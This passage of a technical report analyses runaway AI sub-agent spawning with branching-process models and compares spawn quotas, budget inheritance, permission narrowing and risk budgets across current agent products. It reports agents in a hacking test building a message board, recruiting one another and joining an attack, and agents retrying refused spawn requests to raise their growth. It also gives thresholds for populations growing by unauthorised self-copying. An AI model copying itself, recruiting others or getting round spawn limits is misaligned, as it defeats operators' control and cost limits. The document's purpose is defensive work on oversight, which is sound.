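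Their equation follows the expected population, which is a weakness when every member depends on the same joint attempt. A success adds to the whole population at once and a failure adds nothing, so typical growth depends on the average logarithm of the growth factor. The example fixes only the ratio μ/κ = 0.2. Suppose κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, so that the population multiplies by 1.8 after a success and by 0.8 after a failure. At a success rate of 0.20, the expected size is constant, but the average logarithm is about −0.06 and most populations shrink. The average logarithm turns positive at a success rate of 0.275, which requires about 7,800 agents. With κ = 0.1 and μ = 0.02, each attempt changes the population much less, and the average logarithm turns positive at about 615 agents. The threshold of 463 is therefore more reliable for populations that change in small steps.

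### What is known about the threshold

Crawley and Tanaka describe their theory as a toy model and don't claim that any existing population is near a threshold. Nobody has measured p(N) for adding members without permission, the task that matters here. The evidence that success rises with the number of agents comes from other tasks. In one study that Crawley and Tanaka cite, Zhan and colleagues found that the success rate on software reproduction tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024.

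The published data on cyberattacks cover at most 16 agents. OpenAI reported how often groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents could exploit known software vulnerabilities, at five levels of reasoning effort. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to each level and found values of β from 0.025 to 0.069. With the other numbers from their example, these values give a threshold between about 90 and 1,800 agents. Each fit has only three data points, which many other curves would fit equally well, so Crawley and Tanaka treat the results only as a check that the data don't contradict the model.

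The model also assumes that resources never run short and that the share of members lost doesn't depend on the population's size. Scarce compute would lower κ as the population grew, and a large group might be easier to detect, which would raise μ. Either effect could stop growth above the threshold or prevent it altogether.

Crawley and Tanaka propose "ecological red teaming", which means testing in a controlled environment how the success rate of hacking or self-copying changes with the number of agents, and estimating κ and μ. They also propose "population pacing", which means gradually increasing the number of deployed agents while keeping it below the estimated threshold. The threshold would be estimated again for each new model, because a more capable model needs fewer agents to cross it.

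The first proposal is sound even if their formula is wrong, because a test on a small group can't rule out growth in a large one. The same is true of ordinary spawning. If agents share notes that suggest further subtasks, m could be 0.8 when one tree runs alone and 1.2 when a thousand trees run together. A team that tested one tree at a time would miss the growth that occurs when they run together.

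Pacing is harder to carry out because it relies on a number that is difficult to estimate. Measuring a 10% success rate to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 joint attempts, or 55,000 agent runs with groups of 16. Even if β and the required success rate were known exactly, the threshold in the example could still be anywhere from about 340 to 640. A laboratory would need a wide safety margin and would learn more by testing larger groups directly than by extrapolating from small ones.

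The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows how quickly a cooperating group can grow by recruitment, without reproduction. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a hacking test, each meant to work in isolation. One of them set up a message board, and more than 50 others found it within a few hours. About 1,200 eventually took part, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

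More agents joined as OpenAI launched new batches on July 10 and 11, and activity fell after many runs ended on July 12. A growth rate fitted to those numbers would mostly reflect OpenAI's launch schedule and how easy the board was to find. The incident is better evidence for cooperation. According to METR, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some of them ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. That is consistent with a success rate that rises with N, but it doesn't show how fast.

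## Comparing spawn quotas

Limited compute stops a spawning tree from growing only once the tree has filled the machines. To stop it earlier, an operator needs a spawn quota, a rule that limits how many agents can start, at once or in total. There are five main kinds: an approval rate for spawn requests, a lifetime cap on each agent's children, a cap on children active at the same time, a depth cap, and a total budget for the tree. Some lower the offspring mean, m, and others put a ceiling on the size of the tree. None of the five reliably does both. (All figures for the running example are again illustrations.)

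### Approval rates

Suppose each agent tries to start b children, and the surrounding software approves each attempt independently with probability p. Then m = b × p, so the tree is subcritical only if p is below 1/b. With eight attempts per agent, the software must refuse more than seven in eight. Refusing four in five would leave m at 1.6, which is still supercritical.

The threshold is higher when some approved children crash. In the running example, agents make 2.5 attempts each and 75% of approved children work, so p has to fall from its current 80% to below 1/(2.5 × 0.75), or 53%.

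Yoshiaki Takashita simulated this rule for *Reachability, Not Observation*. A run counted as an escape if the population reached 100,000 agents. The table gives the share of runs that escaped.

| Offspring mean | 2 attempts per agent | 4 attempts | 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 32.9% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 88.8% | 72.0% | 65.1% |

These results agree closely with branching theory, which gives an escape probability of 19.9% for eight attempts and a mean of 1.1 children. For the same mean, agents with more attempts and a lower approval rate escape less often because their number of children varies more.

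Takashita concludes that refusing requests is unnecessary below the threshold and insufficient above it. The first claim is misleading because an agent that makes eight attempts has a mean of m = 0.9 only if the software refuses 89% of them. Refusing more requests also reduces the expected size of the tree, from 10 agents at m = 0.9 to 2 at m = 0.5. The second claim is true if "sufficient" means certain to end the tree. But with eight attempts per agent, lowering m from 3 to 1.1 cut the share of escapes from 97% to 21%, and the surviving trees need about seven generations to double instead of less than one.

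A 0% escape rate is weak evidence that trees stay small, because a tree counts as an escape only if it reaches 100,000 agents. If each agent has a Poisson number of children with a mean of 0.99, about one tree in 60 has more than 1,000 agents and one in 600 has more than 10,000, but only about one in a million reaches 100,000.

The paper's theoretical escape probabilities seem slightly wrong at m = 1, where they are 1.9%, 1.3% and 1.1% for two, four and eight attempts. Extinction is certain at that mean, so all three should be zero, as they are in the simulations. The iteration for the extinction probability probably stopped too early, since stopping it after about 200 steps gives these three figures. The other rows are unaffected because the iteration converges much faster when m isn't close to one.

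A more serious problem for an operator is that b may not stay fixed. Suppose each agent requests eight children and the software approves 11.25% of requests, so m is 0.9. If agents ask a second time for every child the software refuses, each child's chance of starting rises to 21%, and m rises to 1.7. Claude Code is designed to discourage such retries for one of its limits. According to Anthropic, an agent that tries to spawn a sub-agent when too many are running receives an error message with an instruction not to retry.

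### Lifetime caps

A lifetime cap limits how many children one agent can start. An agent that would have exceeded the cap starts exactly the capped number instead, and the new mean is the average of these capped counts. The table gives the new mean for the running example's Poisson distribution and for a negative binomial distribution with the same uncapped mean and a dispersion of 0.1, in which a few agents start most of the children.

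| Lifetime cap | Mean, Poisson | Mean, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 1.50 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.24 |

In the Poisson case, few agents have many children, so a high cap has almost no effect, and only a cap of one makes the tree subcritical. In the negative binomial case, a cap of eight is enough to make the tree subcritical, because it removes 36% of the children while affecting only 5% of agents. An operator therefore needs the whole offspring distribution to choose a cap, and can calculate a cap's effect directly from a log. In the invented log of 200 finished agents, which averaged 1.3 children per agent, a cap of three would lower the mean to 1.05 and a cap of two would lower it to 0.8.

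Caps are whole numbers, so they are a coarse control, but different agents can have different caps. In the running example, the mean is just under one if half the agents have a cap of one and half have a cap of two. It is 0.89 if three quarters have a cap of one and the rest have a cap of two.

A cap of one turns the tree into a chain. An agent with three separate pieces of work can delegate only one of them, which removes the main reason for having sub-agents, their ability to work in parallel. However, the cap makes the total number of agents more predictable. A chain in the running example has 4.5 agents on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9. If the software instead reached the same mean of 0.78 sub-agents per agent by refusing requests at random, the average total would be the same, but the standard deviation would be 8.4.

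A lifetime cap on how many sub-agents each agent can spawn does not limit the size of the whole tree. With a cap of two, the number of agents can double every generation. With a cap of one, the tree is a chain with no maximum length, although only about 1% of chains in the running example are longer than 18 agents.

### The scan limit for computer worms

Network-security researchers had a similar idea for computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. A simple worm tries internet addresses at random and infects any vulnerable machine it finds. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2008) models this as a branching process and proposes limiting the total number of addresses each machine can scan. If the limit is M scans and a share v of all addresses belongs to vulnerable machines, each infected machine infects at most M × v others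 on average. The worm is certain to die out if M is no more than 1/v.

The Code Red worm of 2001 infected about 360,000 machines. If those were all the vulnerable machines, they occupied about one in 11,930 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses. A limit of 10,000 scans per machine would then give a mean of 0.84 new infections per infected machine, and each machine infected at the start would account for about six infections, including its own.

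This is the same threshold as 1/b for approvals, except that the defender limits the number of attempts, because nobody can quickly change how many machines are vulnerable. An operator of AI agents can limit both the attempts and the approval rate. The approval rule needs a cap on attempts, because b otherwise depends on the agents. If the software allows each agent eight attempts, including retries, and approves fewer than one in eight, m stays below one however many children the agents would otherwise request. The operator has to measure the approval rate on current requests, since agents that learn to write more convincing ones would raise it.

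A scan limit can stop a worm with little effect on normal use because an ordinary computer rarely contacts thousands of new addresses. But agents use the same spawn request for useful and runaway delegation, and each agent often makes a similar number of requests in both cases. A lifetime cap low enough to stop runaway delegation will therefore usually restrict useful delegation too.

### Caps on active children

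Many programs limit how many children an agent can have active at the same time. When a child finishes, the parent can start another, so this cap doesn't limit the parent's lifetime offspring. The most children a parent can have is roughly

cap × (parent's lifetime ÷ child's lifetime).

With a cap of five children at a time, a coordinator that runs for eight hours can start up to 240 children that last 10 minutes each. If it requests one every two minutes on average, at random times, and never retries a refused request, the software refuses about 28% of the requests and the coordinator still starts about 172 children. If it retries refused requests later, the cap only delays those children.

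In the running example, a cap on active children has the same effect as a lifetime cap, because parent and child both last exactly 10 minutes and no child can finish before its parent does. But a parent that waits for its children outlives them, so under a cap on active children it can replace them. An operator can tell which case applies by comparing parent and child lifetimes in the log.

A cap can also cover the whole tree, which limits how fast the tree uses compute. The next table uses the version of the running example with random lifetimes averaging 10 minutes. Each tree starts at its cap, and the software refuses requests only while the tree is at the cap.

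| Agents active at once | Average time until the tree dies out | Average number of agents that run in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38 minutes | 8 |
| 10 | 7 hours | 320 |
| 20 | 8 days | 20,000 |

A tree capped at three agents at a time soon dies out by chance, but one capped at 20 runs for days. The bill rises steadily during those days, even though 20 agents may look harmless on a dashboard.

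### Depth caps

A depth cap limits the number of generations below the root. It leaves m unchanged for agents above the cap and sets it to zero for agents at the cap, so every tree ends. The tree has a largest possible size only if the number of children per agent is limited as well. With at most five children per agent and a depth of five, the largest tree has

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 agents.

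The expected size with the running example's mean is only 21 agents. The gap widens quickly with depth:

| Depth cap | Expected agents, m = 1.5 | Largest tree, at most five children each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 156 |
| 5 | 21 | 3,906 |
| 10 | 171 | 12.2 million |

If agents choose independently how many children to spawn, a tree close to the maximum size is almost impossible, since only 2% of agents in the running example would try to spawn five or more. But shared instructions can produce such a tree. If the root's instructions say to split every task among five helpers, and each child receives the same instructions, the tree will have 3,906 agents, nearly 200 times as many as a budget based on the average would cover.

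A depth cap usually interferes with useful work less than a refusal does, because an agent that can't delegate can still do the task itself. In Claude Code, the deepest sub-agents normally don't receive the spawning tool. How much a cap interferes depends on whether subtasks shrink. In the invented log of 100 finished trees, where the mean fell from 2.4 to 0.1, a cap of three would have removed only 57 of 858 agents. In the running example, where the mean stays at 1.5, 42% of agents would be at the cap and unable to delegate. So a depth cap has little effect on trees that would have ended anyway, and mainly limits the ones that need it.

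Some hard tasks need many levels of sub-agents. Gandhi and colleagues' agents went more than six levels deep on hard crafting tasks, and a cap of three would have forced them to divide the work differently or do more of it themselves.

### Total budgets

A total budget limits the number of agents in a whole tree, or the amount of computation it can use. Of the five quotas, only this one bounds every tree by itself, provided all agents draw on the same budget and children don't receive new ones.

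A budget caps the size of a tree but doesn't make it subcritical. In the running example, 58% of trees would grow without limit, and these will exhaust a budget of any size. The average tree therefore uses a little over 58% of the budget, about 584 agents for a budget of 1,000 and about 5,830 for a budget of 10,000. If an operator raises the budget because trees keep running out, about as many will run out as before, and each of those will use more agents.

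Takashita also simulated a total cap. At m = 2, about 90% of populations escaped without a cap, and none escaped with a cap of 4,096 activations. This was guaranteed, because escape means reaching 100,000 agents and the cap lets only 4,096 start. How often populations reach the cap is a more useful measure. Nearly all of those that would have escaped must reach it, so about 90% of populations would use all 4,096 activations.

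In a subcritical system, a budget is a safeguard that interrupts few trees. If each agent's number of children follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.9, a budget of 100 agents interrupts 1.7% of trees and lowers the expected total per tree from 10 agents to about 8.5.

What the software does when the budget runs out also matters. In a growing tree with m = 1.5, the newest generation contains about a third of all the agents so far. If the software stops every agent at once, it loses that generation's unfinished work. If it refuses only new agents, the running ones can finish without new sub-agents, but they continue to use resources after the refusals begin.

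A token budget accounts for usage that a count of agents misses. In Claude Code, for example, an agent can resume a finished sub-agent, which uses more tokens without adding a child to the tree. According to Vaughan's blog post *Rollout Token Budgets* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a token budget. Codex keeps one weighted count of tokens for all the agents in a run, sends reminders as the budget shrinks, and ends the agents' turns when no tokens are left. The reminders should reduce lost work, because agents can stop delegating and write up what they have before the budget runs out.

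### Limits in current products

Default limits change often, so the next table dates each copy of the official documentation.

| Software and date of documentation | Depth below the root | Active at once | Total number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 29 November 2026 | 3 | 20 per session | No limit |
| Codex, 17 June 2026 | 1 | 6 open threads | None listed |
| Codex, 3 September 2026 | No setting listed | Codex picks the default | None listed |
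| OpenAI's Responses API, 18 July 2026 | No fixed limit | 3 in the whole tree | No fixed limit |
| OpenClaw, 25 October 2026 | 5 | 5 children per agent | None listed for ordinary children |

Claude Code's depth limit has come down. A June 2026 changelog entry, quoted in a third-party guide by Kno2gether, allowed five levels, but Anthropic's documentation of 23 November gave three. Users can change both the depth limit and the limit of 20. Anthropic lists several exceptions to the limit of 20. For example, the software doesn't enforce it for sessions in a mode called ultracode, and resumed sub-agents take up a slot without a check. Other features that run agents have their own limits.

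In June, Codex allowed only direct children by default, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, which warned that a greater depth could turn broad instructions to delegate into repeated rounds of spawning. The September copy does not list a depth setting, so it is unclear whether a fixed limit still applies. In June, Codex started sub-agents only when a user explicitly asked for them. By September, instructions stored in a project could also trigger them, and at the highest effort level ChatGPT could delegate without a request. Looser conditions for spawning like these can raise the number of attempts per agent, and so m, even if every cap stays the same.

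OpenAI's Responses API caps the number of sub-agents that can be active at once across the whole tree. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* recommends keeping the default cap of three for most work, but the API sets no upper limit on how high the cap can be raised. The API also doesn't limit the total number of sub-agents, so if agents keep finding work, the tree can run for as long as the application allows.

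OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* sets a default depth limit of five. With at most five active children per agent, this allows 3,906 agents, including the main one, to be active at the same time, compared with 20 sub-agents in an ordinary Claude Code session. The total number of agents created can be higher, because parents can replace children that finish. A user can raise the cap to 20 children per agent, which increases the maximum at the same depth to about 3.4 million active agents, though a single machine would run out of memory long before reaching it.

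OpenClaw limits the total number of sub-agents in one case, its Swarm feature, which starts groups of sub-agents that collect results for one parent. According to OpenClaw, a group can by default have 50 active children and 200 in total, and 32 can run at once. If one of those children starts ordinary children, they run under that child's separate limits.

Most of these defaults limit depth or the number of agents active at once, and few limit the total. Limiting depth or concurrency protects the machine from overload and makes very fast growth unlikely, but it does much less to prevent a long session from gradually becoming expensive.

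### A reported case of runaway cost

Vaughan's *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) cites a Codex user's bug report of runaway spawning, with 632 concurrent "session loop" entries within one second and 248 sessions created over two days. The user's weekly token allowance ran down roughly 20 to 50 times faster than with a single agent. At that rate, an allowance that one agent would use in a week lasts about three to eight hours.

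The case shows how quickly delegation can multiply costs, but it can't be used to estimate m. The account is second-hand and doesn't give the number of children per agent or the depth of the tree. A single agent that started 247 others would produce the same number of sessions as a deep tree with 247 descendants. The loop entries are also hard to interpret. They outnumber the new sessions, so they can't simply be a count of the agents that started in those two days.

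The two explanations call for different quotas. If one agent started nearly all the sessions, a depth cap of one would have changed nothing, and a lifetime cap would have stopped most of them. If the sessions came from a long line of agents with one or two children each, a depth cap would have ended the line early, and a lifetime cap of five would have had no effect. A total budget would have stopped both, so there is good reason to set one before knowing which problem to expect.

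### Which requests each quota refuses

It is tempting to choose the quota that refuses the fewest requests, but at the same average cost they all refuse the same share. Suppose agents in the running example keep trying to start 1.5 children each, whatever the quota, and every approved child works. A tree with an average of E agents then makes 1.5 × E requests on average. Every agent except the root came from an approved request, so the refused share is

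1 − (E − 1)/(1.5 × E).

An operator can keep the average at about eight agents per tree by approving 58% of requests at random, by capping the depth at three, or by giving each tree a total budget of 12 agents. All three methods refuse about 42% of requests, but their effect on useful work depends on which requests they refuse.

Random approval is as likely to block the root's first and most important child as a trivial one deep in the tree. A human reviewer can do better by reading the requests, as long as there are few enough to read. A lifetime cap restricts the agents that split their tasks into the most parts, which may be coordinators the project depends on or agents with faulty instructions. A depth cap blocks the smallest tasks if tasks shrink with depth. A total budget blocks the last requests, which may include the final check of the results.

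For most work, a sensible setup combines a depth cap, a lifetime cap and a total budget. The caps are chosen from the log so that m is below one or soon falls to zero, and the budget is large enough that ordinary trees rarely exhaust it. The share of trees that do exhaust it is a useful warning. If that share rises from 1% to 10% after a model update, m has probably risen, and raising the budget would hide the problem.

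| Quota | Effect on m | Largest possible tree | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate p | Becomes b × p, below one only if p is below 1/b | No limit | Refuses requests at every depth, important or not, unless a reviewer can tell them apart |
| Lifetime cap per agent | Running example: 1.22 with a cap of two, 0.78 with a cap of one | No limit | Restricts agents that split their work widely |
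| Cap on active children per agent | Little or no change if parents outlive their children and ask again | No limit | Mostly delays work |
| Depth cap | Unchanged above the cap, zero at the cap | 3,906 agents with depth five and a lifetime cap of five; no limit without a lifetime cap | The deepest agents do their tasks without help |
| Total budget | Unchanged until the budget runs out | The budget | Refuses the latest requests and may cut off unfinished work |

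## Deciding which budgets and permissions children inherit

A total budget limits a spawning tree only if children can't get new budgets of their own. Whether they can depends on the inheritance rule, which sets what a child receives from its parent. For anything countable, such as tokens, money or permission to spawn, there are three basic rules. Each child can get a fresh copy of the parent's quota, the parent can divide its quota among its children, or all agents can draw on one shared pool.

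### Five spawn permits under each rule

Suppose the root agent of the online-shop security check has five spawn permits, and starting a child uses one. Without a quota, the tree would have seven sub-agents: three reviewers for the login, database and payment code, three checkers, and one agent that writes a test.

If children receive copies of the quota, every new agent starts with five permits. No agent in this tree tries to spawn more than three children, so all seven agents start and the quota has no effect. The largest tree the rule allows has five agents in generation 1, 25 in generation 2 and 125 in generation 3, and only a depth cap would stop its growth. A copied quota of five limits each agent to five children over its lifetime, which hardly changes the running example's mean.

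If parents divide their permits among their children, the root spends three permits on the reviewers and has two left to hand out. It has to choose who gets them before any reviewer has read the code. If it gives one to the login reviewer and one to the payment reviewer, each starts one checker, the login reviewer has to check its second passage itself, and no agent can start the test writer. If the root gives one to the database reviewer instead, that permit goes unused because that reviewer finds nothing to check.

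If all agents draw on one pool, the last two permits go to whichever agent requests them first. A login reviewer that finishes early can take both, leaving none for the payment reviewer, even if the payment code matters more. No permit goes unused as long as some agent is still requesting one.

The tree can't exceed six agents under either division or pooling, because each permit starts at most one child and no step creates a new permit. The next table gives illustrative figures for the running example, assuming that under division each parent splits its leftover permits as evenly as possible.

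| Rule | Largest tree | Online-shop tree | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | No limit | All seven children start | 58% of trees grow without limit |
| Divide | 6 agents | Three to five start, depending on who gets the permits | 4.2 agents on average |
| Pool | 6 agents | Five start | 4.4 agents on average |

### Copied quotas in real software

According to OpenClaw's documentation, each nested agent gets its own eight execution slots rather than a share of the root's. An earlier version of the documentation describes a single queue with eight slots shared by all sub-agents. With shared slots, at most eight sub-agents could run at once, however deep the tree was, while the default limits allow 3,905 when each agent has its own.

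The change has a real benefit. According to OpenClaw, a busy session can no longer use up another session's slots.

Hermes, an agent program from Nous Research, gives each child its own copy of a work limit. According to Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, the limit is 250 tool-calling turns by default, however many the parent has used. Children can't spawn sub-agents unless a user allows it. Nous Research warns that if a user allows three levels, with three children per parent at a time, the bottom level can have 27 agents running at once. With the 12 agents between them and the root, the tree has 39 children, which can take 9,750 turns in total. That total rises further if parents replace children that finish.

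### Budgets that shrink with each generation

A compromise between copying and dividing is to give each child a new budget equal to a fixed fraction of its parent's. Suppose the root has a budget B, every agent spends its whole budget on its own work, and every agent starts k children that each receive a fraction f of its budget. Generation 1 then spends kf × B in total, generation 2 spends (kf)² × B, and the whole tree spends

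B × (1 + kf + (kf)² + (kf)³ + …).

This sum is finite only if kf is below one, in which case it equals B/(1 − kf). With four children at 20% each, kf is 0.8, and the tree spends five times the root's budget. With four children at 30% each, kf is 1.2, so each generation spends 20% more than the one before and the total has no limit.

The threshold is the same as for the offspring mean because kf is the amount of new budget that each dollar creates. If the number of children is random, its mean replaces k. In the running example, f must be below two thirds, and an f of one half gives an expected total of four times the root's budget.

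If every agent uses its full budget and also gives each of five children a budget 20% as large, each generation uses as much in total as the root. After ten generations of descendants, the tree has used 11 times the root's budget. This mistake is easy to make because the children's shares add up to 100%, so the rule looks like it only divides the parent's budget.

Total spending can't grow forever if the software refuses to start a child whose budget is below a set minimum. In a hypothetical tree, the root has $100 and each agent starts four children, each with 30% of its parent's budget. With a $1 minimum, the tree stops after three generations of descendants, with 85 agents and $537 spent. With a one-cent minimum, it stops after seven, with 21,845 agents and $1,650 spent.

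A minimum budget is useful even when kf is below one. With four children each getting 20% of their parent's budget, total spending can't exceed $500, but the number of agents still quadruples each generation while their budgets shrink. An agent that can't afford a single request to its model can do nothing, so the price of a request acts as a minimum in practice, though it may be only a fraction of a cent.

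### Dividing a budget and keeping it divided

Strict division avoids this problem. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes that every agent work under a contract that limits its tokens, money and time, and that the budgets a parent gives its children never add up to more than its own. The paper opens with a reported case in which two agents, in a system with no budget, asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000.

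The scheme also reduces waste. The system typically reserves 10–15% of the budget for coordination and surprises, and when an agent finishes, its unused budget returns to a pool that other agents can use. In the online-shop tree, the database reviewer's unused permit would return to the pool and could go to the second login checker.

Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, require a parent's budget to cover its own spending and its children's budgets. The proof that this keeps the whole tree within the root's budget starts with agents that have no children, which spend at most their own budgets. If each child and its descendants together stay within that child's budget, then the parent and all its descendants stay within the parent's budget. Repeating this step up to the root completes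 the proof. It still holds when agents retry, because retries draw on the same budget.

The proof assumes that each agent stops at its limit, which current software can't guarantee. Ye and Tan point out that the software can't tell how many tokens a request used until the model has answered, so one long answer can exceed the budget. They tested their scheme on 50 research topics, each handled by a researcher, an analyser and a reporter. The budgets satisfied the conservation rule every time, but one agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the software stopped it. The test had only one layer of children, so it provides little evidence about deep trees.

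Returning unused budget can also lead to overspending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a user who authorises two payments and a coordinator that gives agents A and B a permit for one each. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator assumes that A has failed, takes back its permit and gives it to B, which makes another payment. Then A's original payment goes through. The agents have made three payments on an authorisation for two, although every division of the budget was correct.

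Zhu and Wang propose treating the permit as spent until the receiving system confirms that the payment didn't happen. If nobody can find out whether it happened, the permit stays spent. The same caution applies to spawn permits. If a parent takes back the permit of a child that has merely gone silent and starts a replacement, both children may run on one permit.

A similar error can occur when one agent combines the work of two branches. If both branches pass it a reference to the same permit and the software adds them up, the software counts one permit as two.

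### Sharing one pool

In Docker's agent software, as described in *Budget*, agents that name the same budget spend from a shared pool. Docker does this because separate allowances would let a run with N sub-agents spend N times the limit, so the limit would fail in the runs where it is most needed.

Docker checks the budget only between turns, so a run can overshoot by the turn in progress. If 20 agents share any budget that is checked this way, all 20 could be mid-turn when the money runs out. Docker's money limit also doesn't count models without a listed price, so a tree of agents on a privately hosted model could spend without limit unless the user sets a price. Docker can also limit tokens, which avoids this gap.

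A shared pool needs a counter that stays correct when several children use it at once. If one permit is left and two children read the balance at the same moment, both may spawn. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 110 reports of budget problems in open-source agent software, 63 of them confirmed overruns, and placed 11 in a category for delegation to several agents. Khan then reproduced the error with an unguarded shared counter, which overspent in all 30 runs. Three properly guarded alternatives never overspent in 30 runs each. One of them was an ordinary counter with a lock, which makes reading the balance and subtracting from it a single step.

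Khan's solution is a budget that a program can move or split but not copy. Code that uses a budget after giving it away doesn't compile. A parent can therefore share its budget with its children only by dividing it. This protects against mistakes that a lock prevents only when programmers remember to use it.

Pools also depend on a working connection. Zhu and Wang show that if the network splits in two, agents on both sides can't keep spending the same shared unit without risking spending it twice. An agent with a divided budget can keep spending while disconnected, because no other agent can spend its share.

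Early work can use up a shared budget before later work begins. Claude Code used to allow 200 sub-agents per session. Anthropic removed that limit so that long sessions could keep spawning sub-agents, but kept the limits on depth and concurrency. An operator who wants to keep a total limit can guarantee each branch a small share, reserve some of the budget for the final check of the results, and let the branches share the rest.

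### Why permissions have to narrow

Unlike a quota, a permission isn't used up when an agent uses it, so a parent can give two children the same full permission to read a file. The usual safeguard is therefore to narrow permissions at each step. In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a child receives only the permissions that its parent has and its role also calls for, and the surrounding software works out the overlap. For example, if a parent can edit the whole repository but can't read customer records, and the role of test writer covers editing tests and reading those records, the child can only edit tests.

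Hermes uses a simpler version, in which a child gets its parent's tools except for a few, such as those for sending messages and scheduling more work, and the parent can't add any. OpenClaw passes on the parent's tool restrictions and sandbox, but shared login credentials remain available to every agent as a fallback, and no setting turns that off. A child can therefore have fewer tools than its parent but still have access to the same accounts.

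Preventing a child's spending limit from exceeding its parent's doesn't limit what the children spend in total. Zhu and Wang give the example of AIP, a protocol for identifying agents and what they are allowed to do. It passes down a dollar ceiling that can only shrink from parent to child, but it keeps no running balance. Five children with a ceiling of $10 each can together spend $50, even if their parent's ceiling was also $10, unless other software adds up what they spend.

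### The authority reproduction number

The most important permissions are for actions nobody can undo, such as making a payment or sending customer data to an outside address. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Molly Wang, 2026) separates the decision to start a child from the decision to give it these permissions. A child starts in a sandbox, an isolated environment where external controls make the harm in question impossible, such as a copy of a code repository without network access. The child can work there and start more sandboxed children, and it needs permission only for irreversible actions outside the sandbox.

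Suppose an agent with authority starts m children on average, and each child independently receives authority with probability s. An agent with N children passes authority to sN of them on average. Averaging over N gives

authority reproduction number = m × s.

If this number, ms, is below one, authority dies out even if the tree doesn't, and the expected number of agents with authority, including the root, is 1/(1 − ms). When each agent starts three children, ms stays below one if fewer than one child in three receives authority. In the running example, the limit is two in three.

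The formula requires that only agents with authority can pass it on. Suppose instead that a sandboxed child's own children can also receive authority. With s = 0.5 in the running example, ms is 0.75, which looks safe. But an agent with authority also has 0.75 sandboxed children on average, and these have children who may receive authority, and so on down the tree. Counting the first agent with authority on each line of descent gives

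0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 3.

The authority reproduction number is then 3 rather than 0.75. If an operator lets sandboxed agents apply for authority at any depth, the operator has to count these more distant descendants as well as direct children.

### The chance that no agent causes harm

Suppose each agent with authority causes harm with probability p, independently of the others. Let h be the chance that no agent in the tree does. The root must cause no harm, which has probability 1 − p, and the tree below each child with authority must be harmless too, which has probability h. With K such children, all their trees are harmless with probability hᴷ. Averaging this over K gives ψ(h), where ψ is the generating function of the number of children with authority. So

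h = (1 − p) × ψ(h).

This is the equation for the extinction probability with an extra factor of 1 − p. Iterating from h = 1 solves it. The first step gives the chance that the root causes no harm, the second the chance that neither the root nor its children do, and so on. For a Poisson number of children, ψ(h) = e^(ms(h − 1)).

The next table gives 1 − h, the chance of harm somewhere in the tree. The 0.45% figure was calculated for this table by solving the equation, and the others are Wang's.

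| Authority reproduction number | Each agent's risk is 0.5% | Each agent's risk is 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1 | 9.68% | 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

If each agent with authority passes it to an average of 0.6 children, a tree has an average of 2.5 agents with authority, so its risk is about 2.5 times the risk of one agent. Making each agent 500 times safer makes the tree about 500 times safer.

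When agents spawn an average of one sub-agent each, the risk comes mostly from rare large trees. If each agent has probability p of causing harm, a tree with far more than 1/p agents almost certainly contains one that does. The chance that a tree exceeds a given size is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that size, so the tree's risk is proportional to √p. Reducing p by a factor of 500 therefore reduces the tree's risk by a factor of only about 22.

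With a mean of 1.4 children per agent, 51.10% of trees never die out. A tree that keeps growing will eventually have enough agents that one causes harm, however small p is. If each agent is 500 times safer, the tree must grow about 500 times larger before harm is likely. At 40% growth per generation, that takes about 18 more generations, or three hours with the running example's 10-minute generations, so making agents safer delays the harm but hardly changes the chance that it happens.

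Real trees of agents can't grow forever, and limiting the total number of agents with authority makes it worthwhile again to make each agent safer. If at most 1,000 agents can receive authority and each has a 0.001% risk of causing harm, the overall chance of harm is about 0.5% instead of 51.10%. If the risk per agent is 0.5%, the same limit makes little difference, because at least one of 1,000 such agents will almost certainly cause harm.

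Faults shared by all agents also set a minimum risk for the tree. If there is a 1% chance that the model behind every agent has a defect that makes harm certain, the tree's risk is at least 1%, regardless of the authority reproduction number or how safe the agents are otherwise.

### A shared risk budget

Wang's proposal, Progressive Risk Vesting, limits the chance of harm without assuming that agents fail independently. The root starts with a risk budget, the highest acceptable chance that any agent in the tree causes the specified harm. Before each irreversible action, software outside the agents' control, called the governor, sets an upper bound on the chance that the action causes harm. Wang calls this bound a certificate. If the remaining budget covers the bound, the governor subtracts it and allows the action. Otherwise, it blocks the action or requests a less risky version. With a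 5% budget, five actions certified at 1% each would use up the whole budget.

The proof relies on the fact that the chance of at least one event happening is never more than the sum of the events' separate chances. Each action's chance of harm is at most its charge, and the charges never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of any harm is at most 5%. This bound holds whether or not the actions fail independently. If five actions each carry a 1% risk, the chance of any harm is 4.9% if they fail independently and 1% if they always fail together.

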